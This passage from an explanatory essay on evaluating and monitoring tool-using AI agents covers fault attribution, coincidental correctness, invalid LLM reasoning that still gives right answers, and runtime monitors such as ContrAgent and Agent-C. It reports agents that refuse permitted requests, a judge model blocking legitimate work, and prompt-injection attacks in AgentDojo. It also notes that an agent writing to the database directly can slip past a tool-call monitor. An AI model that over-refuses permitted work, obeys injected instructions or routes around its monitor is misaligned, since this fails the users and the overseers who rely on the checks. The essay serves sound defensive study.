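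These figures describe one team's code and aren't an estimate for anyone else's. The team's repaired checks caught all 209 deliberately damaged results, but when the researchers then tried new kinds of damage without changing the checks again, 23.3% got through.

The usual fix is to require that the thing being checked exists. For a refund, the check could require that the agent created at least one refund entry. But that requirement would be wrong for a task the agent should refuse, because the agent should then leave the database unchanged. For such a task, the evaluator needs evidence that the agent considered the request and refused it.

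### Who is at fault when a contract breaks

In Meyer's contracts, a broken precondition is the caller's fault and a broken postcondition is the routine's. This gets more complicated when one routine hands another to a third party to use, as a shop does when it gives an agent a refund tool. Findler and Felleisen (2002), in *Contracts for Higher-Order Functions*, worked out how to assign blame in such cases. In their example, a routine g receives another routine f and has this contract:

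(integer above 9 → integer from 0 to 99) → integer from 0 to 99

The part in parentheses covers f. It requires g to call f only with integers above 9, and f to return an integer from 0 to 99. The last part covers g's result. No program can determine in general whether f will satisfy its part of the contract, so the contract checker tests f's argument and result only when g calls f.

Who is at fault depends on how many arrows have the broken condition on their left-hand side. If the number is even, g is at fault, and if it is odd, g's caller, who supplied f, is at fault. Suppose g calls f with 0. The broken condition, "above 9", is to the left of both arrows, so g is at fault. If g correctly passes 10 and f returns −10, the broken condition is to the left of only the outer arrow, so g's caller is at fault.

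An agent with a refund tool is in the position of g, and the shop is its caller:

| Condition | Arrows to its right that count | At fault if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The agent uses the tool only on eligible orders | 2 | The agent |
| The tool pays the right amount | 1 | The shop |
| The customer's request ends up settled | 0 | The agent |

In run B, the agent is at fault for the wrong card if it passed the card number to the tool, but the shop is at fault if the tool was supposed to find the purchase card by itself.

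Contracts between components that run side by side usually consist of an *assumption* about what the others will do and a *guarantee* that applies if they do it. A monitor can check both during a run. For example, the agent might assume that the eligibility lookup is accurate and guarantee to refund only eligible orders. If the lookup wrongly reports that order 17 is eligible, the agent can refund it without breaking its contract. But the contract then holds only because its assumption was false, which is no evidence that the agent handles refunds well.

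*Synchronous Agents, Verification, and Blame* (2023) deals with actions that need two parties to cooperate. If the party with the main obligation doesn't attempt the action, that party is at fault, whatever the other does. If it attempts the action and the other party doesn't cooperate, the other party is at fault. So if an agent requests a refund and the payment service ignores the request, the service has broken the contract.

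### Credit for a good result

The same paper proves that if a contract holds, nobody is to blame. That is sensible for a theory of fault, but it means an evaluator can't use contracts to decide who deserves credit. To assign fault, the evaluator looks for a broken condition and the party responsible for it. When everything has gone well, no condition is broken, so the evaluator has to ask what would have happened otherwise, which brings back the difficulties with backups and the choice of variables.

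Being at fault is also different from causing a wrong result. The agent in run F is at fault because it breaks the shop's rule by paying before it checks eligibility, even though the refund is correct. When the lookup returns a wrong answer, the agent's call causes a wrong refund, but the agent isn't at fault.

Credit is harder to assign when several agents contribute. Suppose a refund requires one agent to check eligibility and another to issue the money. The task fails if either agent is removed, so each seems to deserve all the credit. In a second case, two agents independently review an order for fraud and both block it, though one block would have been enough. Neither seems to deserve any credit, because the order is still blocked if either one is removed. Under Halpern's 2015 definition, each agent in the refund case is a cause, but in the fraud case only the two together are a cause.

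*What Causes a System to Satisfy a Specification?* (Chockler, Halpern and Kupferman) gives each component a *degree of responsibility* instead of a yes-or-no verdict. The degree is 1/(1 + k), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the result depends on that component. Each fraud reviewer has a degree of 1/2, because the result depends on one reviewer once the other no longer blocks the order. The two refund agents each have a degree of 1. A degree measures how critical a component is, but it isn't a share of the credit, because the refund agents' degrees add up to 2.

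The number of runs needed to measure contributions by experiment grows quickly with the size of the team. A team of ten agents has 1,024 possible combinations of members, and each combination needs several runs because the agents' behavior varies. Removing an agent may also change what the others do. If the eligibility agent is missing, the refund agent might notice and do the lookup itself, which it did not do in the original run. An evaluator could follow Halpern and hold the other agents' actions fixed by replaying them from the log, but the replayed messages may make no sense without the removed agent.

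Fault is also harder to locate in a team, because an agent can pass on someone else's mistake. *Does Blame Shifting Work?* (Lazarek, King and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a program that lists prime numbers. A routine called "sift" should remove multiples of each prime but doesn't, so the final list contains 4. Only the final list has a contract precise enough to catch the error, so the blame falls on the list. When the programmer adds a precise contract to the routine that supplies the list, the blame moves to that routine. When "sift" gets a precise contract too, the blame moves to "sift", where the bug is.

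Following the blame in this way led to the faulty component in most of the cases that Lazarek and colleagues tested. It failed in others because the programming language couldn't express the necessary contract. Contracts between AI agents could also be hard to express. Suppose a refund agent pays out on an ineligible order because the eligibility agent told it to. A contract on the eligibility agent's answer would trace the fault to that agent, and it is easy to write if the answer is yes or no. If the agents send each other paragraphs of advice, someone has to decide what counts as a wrong paragraph before they can write the contract.

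## Correct results from faulty methods

In run E the agent does cause the refund, but it swaps the digits of order 17 and reads the eligibility of order 71 instead. The result is right only because both orders are eligible. If only one had been eligible, the same method would have led to a wrong payment or a wrong refusal.

Software testers call this *coincidental correctness*: a program gives the right output even though the run exercised a fault. Abou Assi, Trad and colleagues (2018), in *Coincidental Correctness in the Defects4J Benchmark*, trace the term to a doctoral thesis by Timothy Budd from 1980. A fault causes a visible failure only if three conditions hold:

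1. The run reaches the faulty part of the program.
2. The fault makes the program's state wrong.
3. The wrong state makes the output wrong.

In the *weak* form of coincidental correctness, the run reaches the fault but the program's state stays correct. In the *strong* form, the fault corrupts the state, but the corruption never reaches the output.

Swapping digits can produce either form. If a customer asks about order 44, the swap changes nothing and the agent reads the right record, which is the weak form. Run E is the strong form, because the agent reads the wrong order's record but uses only one fact from it, "eligible", and the right record has the same fact.

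### A median function with one wrong letter

A common teaching example is a function that should return the median (the middle value) of three numbers x, y and z:

```
m = z
if y < z:
    if x < y:        m = y
    else if x < z:   m = y      (fault: should be m = x)
else:
    if x > y:        m = y
    else if x > z:   m = x
return m
```

For the input (3, 3, 5), m starts at 5. Since y is less than z, the program compares x with y. They are equal, so it compares x with z, finds that 3 is less than 5, and reaches the faulty line, which sets m to y. The correct line would have set m to x, but x and y are both 3, so the state is right and the test passes, an instance of the weak form. For (2, 1, 3), the program takes the same path and returns 1, but the median is 2.

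The program reaches the faulty line only when y ≤ x < z, and the line produces a wrong result only when x and y also differ. Three different numbers can come in six orders, and only y < x < z exposes the fault. The program is therefore right five times out of six on random triples of different numbers.

This also means that running the faulty line isn't enough to find the fault. Abou Assi and colleagues list six tests of the function, and only (2, 1, 3) fails. To save time, testers often cut a set of tests down to the fewest that still run all the same lines. Here that takes four tests, which can be chosen in two ways. One set includes (2, 1, 3), but the other has (3, 3, 5) instead, so all four of its tests pass despite the fault.

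### How a wrong state disappears

*An Empirical Study on Failed Error Propagation in Java Programs* (Jahangirova, Clark and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of the strong form. A function should add 2 to its input but multiplies it by 3 instead. If the result is positive, the function then keeps only the remainder after division by 4. For the input 5, it calculates 15 instead of 7, but both leave a remainder of 3. For the input 4, it calculates 12 instead of 6, and the different remainders, 0 and 2, expose the error. The faulty function is right for every odd positive number and wrong for every even one, so tests on 5, 7, 9 and 11 would all pass.

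Taking a remainder hides errors because it turns many different numbers into a few. The *domain-to-range ratio* measures this loss of information by dividing the number of possible inputs to a step by the number of possible outputs. In an example from Abou Assi and colleagues, x can be any whole number from 1 to 5, and a fault has set it to 4. These three steps have the same ratios as the ones in their example:

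| What the next step calculates | Result for x = 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Ratio | The error disappears if x should have been |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice x | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 5/5 = 1 | (never) |
| Remainder of x after division by 3 | 1, 2, 0, 1, 2 | 5/3 = 1.67 | 1 |
| Whether x is at least 3 | no, no, yes, yes, yes | 5/2 = 2.5 | 3 or 5 |

In a shop with 100,000 orders, checking whether an order is eligible reduces 100,000 possible records to two answers, a ratio of 50,000. Mixing up two orders will therefore often leave the result unchanged. How often depends on how common each answer is, which the ratio doesn't measure. If half of the orders are eligible, two random orders have the same eligibility 50% of the time. If 90% are eligible, they match 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). A later measure called *squeeziness* accounts for these frequencies, and according to Abou Assi and colleagues, it correlates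 more closely with hidden errors than the ratio does.

### How often software passes by coincidence

Defects4J is a collection of 395 real bugs from six Java projects, with the fix for each bug and the project's own tests. Abou Assi and colleagues added two checkers to each faulty program. One reported when a test reached the bug, and the other when the program's state differed from what the fixed code would have produced.

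Tests failed 930 times. They passed 35,466 times despite a corrupted state (strong coincidental correctness) and another 56,274 times after reaching the bug without corrupting anything (weak coincidental correctness). Each failure was therefore matched by 38.1 strong and 60.5 weak cases on average.

These averages depend heavily on one project, the Closure compiler. Without it, the ratios are 7.2 and 8.3. Most of a project's tests are unrelated to any given bug, so the strong form made up only 2.3% of all test runs, but it made up 30% among tests that called the method containing the bug.

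Coincidental correctness was more common in higher-level tests, which run more of the program, although Abou Assi and colleagues call the trend across projects not very strong. An average Closure test runs 734 methods, compared with 9 for the Lang library. In a longer run, a wrong value passes through more steps that might hide it. In all 464 strongly coincidentally correct tests that the researchers examined from two other programs, the state was still corrupted when the faulty function ended, and the error disappeared only later.

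An earlier study by some of the same researchers covered 19,873 tests and found that 15.7% were strongly coincidentally correct and 56.4% weakly so. Most of the programs were small, and all the bugs were artificial. The share of strongly coincidentally correct tests ranged from zero in 41 faulty versions to 99.3% in one.

Jahangirova and colleagues got a very different result with faulty methods from Defects4J. They ran the methods individually 258,372 times on newly generated inputs. The fault was visible from outside the method in 54% of the runs and never corrupted the state in the other 46%. The weak form was therefore common, but the strong form, in which the state is corrupted with no visible effect, never occurred. When they ran the whole Closure compiler on real JavaScript files, the strong form occurred in 60 of 528 runs (11.4%), though 41 of those came from a single bug.

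The two studies' results differ partly because they define a correct output differently. Jahangirova and colleagues compared everything visible outside the method. Abou Assi and colleagues counted any passing test, even if the final state was wrong somewhere the test didn't check. Such a test has the same kind of gap as the refund check that passes run B. Abou Assi and colleagues' figure of 38.1 is too high as a measure of correct results from faulty runs, because it includes an unknown number of wrong results that the tests missed.

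Both studies found more hidden errors in tests of whole systems, and an outcome check on an agent is a test of a whole system. Jahangirova and colleagues recommend also checking intermediate results in such tests. In the shop, comparing the order number in the agent's lookup with the one in the customer's request would immediately reveal the fault in run E.

### Right answers from invalid reasoning

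Language models can also reach correct answers by methods that don't work in general. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sorts such solutions into six types. In an example of one type, 16/64 is simplified to 1/4 by cancelling the 6s. That is correct, but cancelling the 3s in 13/34 also gives 1/4, which is wrong. In another example, a sign error gives x = −5 instead of 5, but the final answer is still correct because the question asks for the absolute value of x.

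In a *miracle step*, a confused derivation suddenly produces the correct answer without justification. Mang and colleagues suspect that models have often memorized these answers during training. When they made a small model answer without showing any reasoning, its 64 most likely answers included the correct one for 83% of the problems where it had taken a miracle step, compared with 63% for the other types of invalid reasoning.

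Rewarding only final answers can leave faulty reasoning uncorrected. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman et al., 2022) compared two ways of training a model on grade-school mathematics. One version learned only from whether its final answers were right, while the other learned to imitate step-by-step solutions written by people. Each version wrote 96 solutions per problem, and a separate scoring model chose one. Their final-answer error rates were similar, at 16.6% for outcome training and 14.8% for imitation. But among solutions with correct answers, human raters found a wrong step in 12.4% of those from the outcome-trained model and 4.4% of those from the other. The raters often disagreed, so the size of this gap is uncertain.

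The gap shrank when Uesato and colleagues rewarded the model for high scores from a scoring model instead of for right answers. The rate of wrong steps fell to 5.5%, even though the scoring model had learned only from final answers. Its scores matched people's judgments of the steps better than they matched the correctness of the final answers. Feedback on outcomes can therefore encourage sound reasoning indirectly, at least on these simple problems.

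By 2025, models could solve math competition problems, but their final answers were still a poor guide to whether their proofs were valid. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored similarly on final answers. Also requiring a valid proof reduced o3's score by almost 30% and Gemini's by 8%.

The newest measurements vary widely, mainly because researchers disagree about what makes a solution invalid. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) looked for false steps in 237 solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard benchmark. Of the 154 solutions with a right answer, 24 contained a false step. Most of these errors were harmless because the model later corrected them, they concerned a side remark, or the answer didn't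 depend on them. Only two solutions lacked a valid argument for their answer.

In one of those two, the task was to count the eigenvalues below 14 in a theory with extra dimensions. The model wrongly assumed that every eigenvalue except zero occurs exactly twice, so it counted zero and one pair, for a total of three. The actual eigenvalues below 14 are zero, about 11.79 and about 11.85, so three is correct. If the cutoff had been 11.82, the correct answer would have been two, which is impossible if the nonzero eigenvalues come in identical pairs.

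*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader definition, which counts a solution as invalid if the model guesses or searches for the answer instead of deriving it in the way the problem was meant to test. A panel of AI judges applied this definition to 3,528 solutions to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The panel flagged 8.2% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's right answers, about 21% of those from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and 44.1% of those from GPT-4.1, a much weaker model. Among all solutions, right or wrong, the flagged share rose from 2.2% on easy problems to 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam.

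Much of the difference between the two studies comes from their definitions. Yeadon and colleagues would accept a correct formula that a model guessed, because it is not a false step, but Ren and colleagues would not. The judges' mistakes add to the uncertainty, because they agreed with human experts on only 75.4% of solutions. Ren and colleagues call their rates lower bounds because the judges missed 39% of the shortcuts experts had identified. But the judges also flagged 17% of the solutions that experts considered sound. With those error rates, the judges would overcount shortcuts whenever fewer than about 30% of solutions contain them, which may well be true of the stronger models. The 2.2% rate on easy problems suggests that false alarms are rarer there, though.

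Some of the flagged methods are also reliable. One problem gives a 32-digit number and asks for the six consecutive primes whose product it is. The model took the sixth root, about 200,162, and multiplied sequences of nearby primes until one product matched. Ren and colleagues object that this search replaces the intended reasoning. But a number has only one set of prime factors, so a matching product proves that the answer is right, and the same search would work on other numbers of this kind. The objection matters if the benchmark is supposed to measure skill in number theory, but it is no reason to expect the method to produce wrong answers.

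Ratings of coding agents have a similar problem. *AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal et al., 2026) rated 1,136 passing runs on SWE-bench Verified and called 122 of them (10.7%) "lucky". Its score measures how orderly a run was and how closely it resembled other successful runs, not whether the method would work on another task. The paper classified 41 of the lucky runs as partial fixes that weak tests let through and 15 as valid but unusual approaches. Most of the remaining 66 (5.8% of the passing runs) reached a working fix through repeated attempts. Trial and error is untidy, but it can be reliable if the tests are good enough to show whether a fix works.

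### What a pass says about the method

Suppose a shop thinks it equally likely that its agent uses a sound method or a faulty one. The sound method passes 95% of tasks and the faulty one 40%. After one pass on a randomly chosen task, Bayes' theorem gives the probability that the method is sound:

(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.40) = 0.70

The effect of several passes is easier to calculate using odds. Each independent pass multiplies the odds in favor of the sound method by 0.95/0.40, or about 2.4. Five passes multiply them by about 76, which raises the probability that the method is sound to 99%. A failure multiplies the odds by 0.05/0.60, or 1/12, so it cancels out almost three passes.

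The calculation for five passes requires a new random task each time. Suppose the shop instead tests order 17 five times, and that either method always gives the same result on the same order. After the first pass, the agent is certain to pass the other four times whichever method it uses, so the probability stays at 70%.

Real agents vary more than this, but they still tend to pass or fail the same tasks repeatedly, as GPT-4o did on τ-bench. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports that DeepSWE-preview, a coding model, succeeded in 34.4% of single attempts at a set of tasks and solved 15.5% of the tasks in all five attempts. If the tasks were all equally hard, it would have solved only 0.5% of them every time. This consistency does not prove that an agent's method is sound, because a faulty method can also be consistent.

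Passing new tasks can provide almost no evidence that an agent's method is sound. If 95% of a shop's orders are eligible, an agent that always checks the wrong order's eligibility will still get the right result about 90% of the time. If an agent with a sound method passes 95% of tasks, each pass multiplies the odds that the method is sound by only 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. Five passes raise the probability that it is sound from 50% to only 57%, and reaching 99% takes about 85 passes.

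The most informative inputs are therefore those on which a sound method and a suspected faulty one give different results. To find out whether the agent swaps digits, the shop should test it on pairs of orders like 17 and 71, with one eligible and the other not. An agent that always swaps the digits will fail every such test, so a single pass rules out constant swapping. If the agent swaps them only occasionally, the shop needs many pairs to catch it. For the median function, the informative inputs are those with y < x < z, and for the function that multiplies by 3, they are the even numbers.

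Choosing such inputs requires some idea of what the fault might be. Without one, the shop can vary whatever a shortcut might depend on, such as the order number, the amount, the customer's wording and, most importantly, whether the order is eligible. But passing a test is evidence only against faults that would have changed the result on that input. An agent that reads the right order but ignores the refund deadline will pass every test with a recent order, however many pairs of order numbers the shop tries.

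## What a monitor can decide from the record of a run

In run F, the agent pays the refund before looking up the order's eligibility. The final database is the same as after run A, so no outcome check can distinguish the two runs. But the trace is "refund, lookup" instead of run A's "lookup, refund". A monitor can use this difference once someone has written the shop's rule in a form that a program can check.

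### Writing a rule about order

A common language for such rules is *linear temporal logic*, which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977. It adds operators for time to the usual "and", "or" and "not". At any point in a trace:

- *next* P means that P is true of the following event.
- *eventually* P means that P is true of the current event or a later one.
- *always* P means that P is true of the current event and every later one.
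- P *until* Q means that Q is true of the current event or a later one, and that P is true of every event from now until then.

The last operator seems to fit the rule "no refund before an eligibility lookup":

(not refund) until lookup

This version is too strict, because "until" requires the lookup to happen at some point. An agent that only answered a question about delivery times would violate it. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, therefore add a second option for runs without any refund:

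((not refund) until lookup) or (always not refund)

Run A satisfies the first half because its first event is the lookup, so no refund comes before it. Run F violates both halves because the lookup comes only after a refund.

A program can translate such a formula into an *automaton*, a machine that reads one event at a time and remembers only which of a few states it is in. The automaton for the refund rule has three states and starts in "unchecked". From there, a lookup moves it to "checked" and a refund moves it to "violated". It never leaves either state, and other events have no effect.

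| Events read | Run A | Verdict | Run F | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Unchecked | Undecided | Unchecked | Undecided |
| First | Lookup: checked | True | Refund: violated | False |
| Second | Refund: checked | True | Lookup: violated | False |

The late lookup in run F doesn't help, because nothing leads out of "violated".

The rule doesn't mention order numbers, so it accepts run E, in which the agent looked up order 71 before refunding order 17. It also accepts an agent that looks up one order and then refunds ten others. A better rule applies to each order separately:

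for every order o: always (refund of o → an earlier lookup found o eligible)

To check this, a monitor has to remember which orders the agent has looked up and what each lookup returned. The new rule catches run E as well as run F, but it still misses the wrong card in run B.

The trace may not contain the number of the right card. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system, Agent-C, that handles this by letting rules query the database. One of its rules for τ-bench's shop permits a refund only if the payment method matches the one on record for the order or is a gift card. Agent-C looks up the recorded method before the refund tool runs, so it would detect the wrong card in run B, provided the agent passes the card number to the tool.

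### Verdicts on an unfinished run

A monitor that works during a run has to give verdicts before it knows how the run will end. *Time for Timed Monitorability* (Grosen, Kauffman and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual three verdicts: *true* if every possible continuation satisfies the rule, *false* if every possible continuation violates it, and *undecided* otherwise. The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026) prove that a verdict of true or false is permanent.

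For some rules, a monitor can return a verdict of false as soon as something goes wrong. A rule is a *safety property* if every run that violates it reaches a point after which no continuation can satisfy it. The refund rule is one example, and the premature refund is that point. A *liveness property* requires something to happen eventually, and any unfinished run can still go on to satisfy it.

Alpern and Schneider (1985) formally defined liveness in *Defining Liveness* and proved that every trace property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The strict first version of the refund rule, for example, combines the safety property "no refund before a lookup" with the liveness property "eventually a lookup". The agent that talked about delivery times violated only the liveness property.

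Suppose the shop also wants the agent to confirm every refund to the customer:

always (refund → eventually confirmation)

Suppose every refund must eventually be confirmed, and the agent refunds order 17 at step 5 but still hasn't confirmed it by step 50. The monitor can't return false, because the confirmation might come at step 51. If it does come, the monitor can't return true either, because the agent might make another refund and never confirm that one. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so the verdict stays undecided for as long as the run continues. Grosen and colleagues discuss a rule of the same form, "every request is eventually granted", and call monitoring it futile.

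That work is about systems that run forever, but an agent's session ends. At that point there are no continuations left to consider, and either every refund has a later confirmation or at least one doesn't. So for this rule, the monitor gives its verdict no earlier than an outcome check would.

The shop also has to decide when a run ends. If a nightly job emails the confirmations, a record that stops when the customer closes the chat will show a violation in every correct run.

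A deadline turns the requirement into a safety property. "The agent confirms every refund within ten minutes" is false as soon as ten minutes pass without a confirmation. The monitor needs a clock to detect the violation, because no event marks it.

Before building a monitor, it makes sense to ask whether it could ever reach a verdict. In Bollig's definition, a rule is *monitorable* if every unfinished run can continue in some way that makes the verdict true or false. All safety properties are monitorable, and so is a rule like "the agent eventually looks up the order", which becomes true at the first lookup. The confirmation rule without a deadline is not monitorable if sessions never end.

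Researchers define monitorability differently. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability with Applications to Regular Properties* gives the example "failure never occurs and eventually success is reached". This rule is monitorable in Bollig's sense, because a failure could occur at any time and make the verdict false. But if the system never fails and never succeeds, it violates the rule and the monitor never detects the violation. Stricter definitions therefore exclude the rule. Someone who relies on a monitor needs to know which definition its designers used, because Bollig's doesn't guarantee that the monitor will detect every violation.

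### What a monitor can prevent by stopping a run

If a monitor reads each tool call before the tool runs, it can stop the agent instead of only reporting what it did. Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) works out which rules a monitor can enforce in this way. The argument has three steps:

1. The monitor sees only the current run, so the rule must be one that each run satisfies or violates by itself. This excludes limits on what an agent's messages reveal about secret data, for example, which depend on a comparison with other possible runs.
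2. The monitor doesn't know the future, and the run could end at any moment. It therefore can't let an unacceptable run continue in the hope that a later step will put things right.
3. The monitor must reject a violating run after a finite number of steps.

Any rule that meets all three conditions is a safety property, so no monitor can enforce a liveness property just by stopping runs. If the agent has paid a refund but not yet confirmed it, stopping the agent means the confirmation will never come. Schneider's example is a seller whose customer has paid for a service. A monitor can block every action by the seller except providing the service, but the seller can still do nothing.

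Some safety properties are unenforceable too. Schneider considers the rule that nobody may have to wait longer than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. Each violation happens at a definite moment, but a monitor can't prevent it by stopping the program, because time keeps passing.

*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes actions a monitor can block from those it can only observe, such as clock ticks. In one example, a rule forbids logging in for three time units after a failure, and a monitor can enforce it by blocking the login. Another rule requires a delivery within three time units of each request. A monitor can't enforce this rule because a clock tick completes the violation, and the monitor can't block the tick.

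In the shop, likewise, a monitor can enforce the rule "no refund more than 24 hours after its approval" by blocking a late refund. It can detect a breach of the rule "the agent confirms every refund within ten minutes" but can't prevent one.

Basin and colleagues also require a monitor to be *sound*, meaning it prevents every violation, and *transparent*, meaning it never stops a run that complies with the rule. A monitor that blocked every refund would be sound for the eligibility rule but not transparent, because it would deny refunds to eligible customers.

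These results assume that the monitor receives a complete and correct record and that the agent can't tamper with it. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some hard to find, and that a rule about sending has to cover them all. If the shop's agent can write to the database directly, it can create a refund entry without calling the refund tool. An automaton that recognizes only calls to that tool will stay in "unchecked" even though the refund goes out.

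### Contracts for an agent's tool calls

ContrAgent (Xiao et al., September 2026) monitors an agent and blocks individual calls instead of ending the run. Each of its rules is a contract with an assumption and a guarantee, both written in temporal logic. The assumption can refer only to things outside the agent's control, such as tool results, user input and permissions. The guarantee can also refer to the agent's own calls, including their arguments and how often it has made them.

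During a run, each contract has one of three values:

- *Idle*: the assumption is false whatever happens next, so the agent no longer has to meet the guarantee.
- *Fail*: the guarantee is false whatever happens next, and the assumption might still hold.
- *Active*: neither of these is the case.

An active contract may still have unmet obligations, such as confirming a refund. When the session ends, ContrAgent evaluates the contract's assumption and guarantee formulas on the complete trace. If the assumption held but the guarantee did not, the contract's status changes to "fail".

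In one of the paper's examples, the guarantee requires an approval, forbids refunds before it, and limits refunds to $42. The assumption is "true", so it always holds. The agent obtains the approval and then proposes a refund of $50. The order is correct, but the condition "amount ≤ 42" is false for this call and no later event could change that, so the contract's value becomes "fail" before the refund tool has run.

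ContrAgent then blocks the call, removes it from the trace and sends the agent a message with the name of the contract, a short explanation and, where possible, the next step. If the agent proposed a refund too early, the message could include an instruction to call the policy check first. The agent can then try again.

In another example, a contract assumes that the policy service supplies valid authorization data. If the service returns recognizably invalid data, the contract becomes idle and ContrAgent attributes the problem to the environment. It would not detect wrong data that looks valid.

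ContrAgent can't force the agent to confirm a refund, for the reasons Schneider gave. At the end of the session, it lists any unfinished obligations and prompts the agent to complete them. If the agent still doesn't, the contract fails.

### Results on SOPBench

Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on SOPBench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks in seven areas, including banking, hotels and healthcare. Each area has a standard operating procedure that permits some tasks and forbids others. *Success* is the share of permitted tasks that the agent completed, and *safety* is the share of forbidden tasks that it did not carry out. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small Google model from 2025, and received 40 tasks in each area.

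| Setup | Success | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Agent without the procedure | 91% | 32% |
| Agent with the procedure in its instructions | 64% | 94% |
| Second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

ContrAgent raised safety from 32% to 98% and lowered success by one percentage point. But nobody had told the agent in the first row the rules, so its 32% doesn't measure disobedience. The agent in the second row had written instructions, which makes it a fairer comparison for safety, and there the gain is only four points. The difference in success is bigger, because that agent refused many requests that the procedure allowed. Its success fell as the rules multiplied, to 18% on tasks with ten or more constraints, where ContrAgent's was 100%. The judging model was as safe as ContrAgent on average but blocked most legitimate work, so it was far from transparent in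 Basin and colleagues' sense.

ContrAgent's safety also depended less on the model. When the procedure was only in the instructions, switching to Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a weaker model, lowered safety from 94% to 45%. With ContrAgent, safety stayed at 98%, although success dropped to 68%, because blocking bad calls doesn't make an agent more capable.

Two of the remaining shortfalls had little to do with the contracts. In healthcare, success fell from 90% to 83% because the agent didn't retry after ContrAgent blocked a call. In the university tasks, safety reached only 83%. According to Xiao and colleagues, the agent made a permitted change, but SOPBench scores by outcome and couldn't distinguish it from the forbidden one.

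The 98% figure doesn't hold for every set of runs. When Xiao and colleagues replayed the same contracts over 5,435 recorded unsafe runs by 23 models, the contracts caught about 75%. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model in the live test, they caught 55% of 95 unsafe runs. When the researchers corrected the monitor's most influential reading, whether the forbidden action had succeeded, the overall rate rose by only 0.3 percentage points. They attribute the misses to rules that the contracts didn't cover. For 19 of the 23 models, the contracts raised false alarms on under 1% of safe runs.

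The contracts were therefore incomplete specifications, like the refund check that ignores the card. A language model drafts ContrAgent's formulas from policy documents, and a program translates them back into English for people to review. Reviewers can spot a wrong formula, but a missing one is harder to notice.

Agent-C also improved compliance without making the agents less useful. On τ-bench's shop and airline tasks, Kamath and colleagues report that it raised compliance with the tool rules from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. The 100% is expected, because Agent-C never lets through a call that violates its specification. The share of tasks completed within the rules is more informative, and it rose from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5.

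### Errors that leave no mark on the record

Even a complete set of rules is no help if the violation doesn't show up in the record. Bollig illustrates this with small systems that can contain a hidden error. An observer sees an ordinary step as p and a certain signal as r, but can't see the error itself. A normal run of either system below consists of ordinary steps forever. In the faulty runs, the error happens during the third step:

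| System | What the observer sees in a normal run | What the observer sees in a faulty run |
|---|---|---|
| First | p p p p p p ... | p p p p r r ... |
| Second | p p p p p p ... | p p p p p p ... |

In the first system, the signal r appears two steps after the error and never appears without one, so the observer can infer that the error happened. Bollig calls such a system *diagnosable*. In the second system, faulty and normal runs look the same forever, so no monitor can tell them apart.

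Another system lies between these two. An error in it always produces a signal eventually, but any number of ordinary steps can come first. However long an observer waits without seeing the signal, they can't be sure that no error has occurred.

Some monitor can reliably detect an error within D steps unless two possible runs, one with the error and one without, produce the same observations until D steps after the error. Any monitor must give two such runs the same verdict, so it either misses the error in one or raises a false alarm in the other. With a finite model of the system, a computer can search for such pairs efficiently. Nobody has such a model of a language-model agent, but people can still look for pairs by hand.

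An observer who sees only the final database cannot tell runs A and F apart, but a monitor that reads every call can. Even that monitor cannot distinguish A from G, because they differ only in what the agent would have done if the lookup had returned a different result.

What a monitor can decide also depends on how long the recording continues. Suppose the payment service accepts a refund but the bank returns the money three days later. If the log includes the returned payment, the shop is like Bollig's first system. If the evaluators close the log when the conversation ends, the shop is like the second, and the failed refund looks the same as a successful one.

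### Rules about approvals that nobody recorded

An October 2026 study shows what happens to rules about history when the recorded runs leave out the relevant history. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, replayed existing records through MonPoly, an established monitor for temporal rules. They didn't run any agents themselves. Their five rules have the same form:

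always (risky action → an earlier approval)

The risky actions are deleting things, switching off protections, moving money, sending data out, and changing settings or operating devices.

The main set of records covered GPT-4o runs from AgentDojo. In most of them, an attacker tried to make the agent do something its user hadn't asked for. At least one rule fired in 1,354 of the 1,931 runs where the attack succeeded (70.1%), but also in 36 of the 123 runs without any attack (29.3%, 95% confidence interval 22.0% to 37.8%).

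None of the 6,899 records contained an approval, so the condition "an earlier approval" was always false and each rule reduced to "no risky action". Kekatos and colleagues point out that a list of keywords would have given the same verdicts. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, where moving money is the agent's normal work, the rules fired in 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of harmless runs. Kekatos and colleagues recommend using such rules to choose runs for people to review, because a monitor that blocked calls at these rates would stop too much legitimate work.

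On STAC, a collection of 483 recorded sequences of tool calls with harmful endings, MonPoly flagged 347. Three other monitors, one of which has a machine-checked proof of correctness, also flagged 347. All four missed the rest because the record they were given was incomplete, not because the monitoring software was faulty.

Before any monitor runs, a program has to convert the raw log into events, and mistakes at that stage affect every verdict. Kekatos and colleagues identified approvals and risky actions by words in the tools' names. At first, their patterns for approvals included "ack", which also matched tools for the messaging service Slack. Some tools that only read data were also counted as approvals or payments. Correcting these mistakes raised the detection rate from 61.6% to 70.1% and lowered the rate of alarms in harmless runs from 31.7% to 29.3%.

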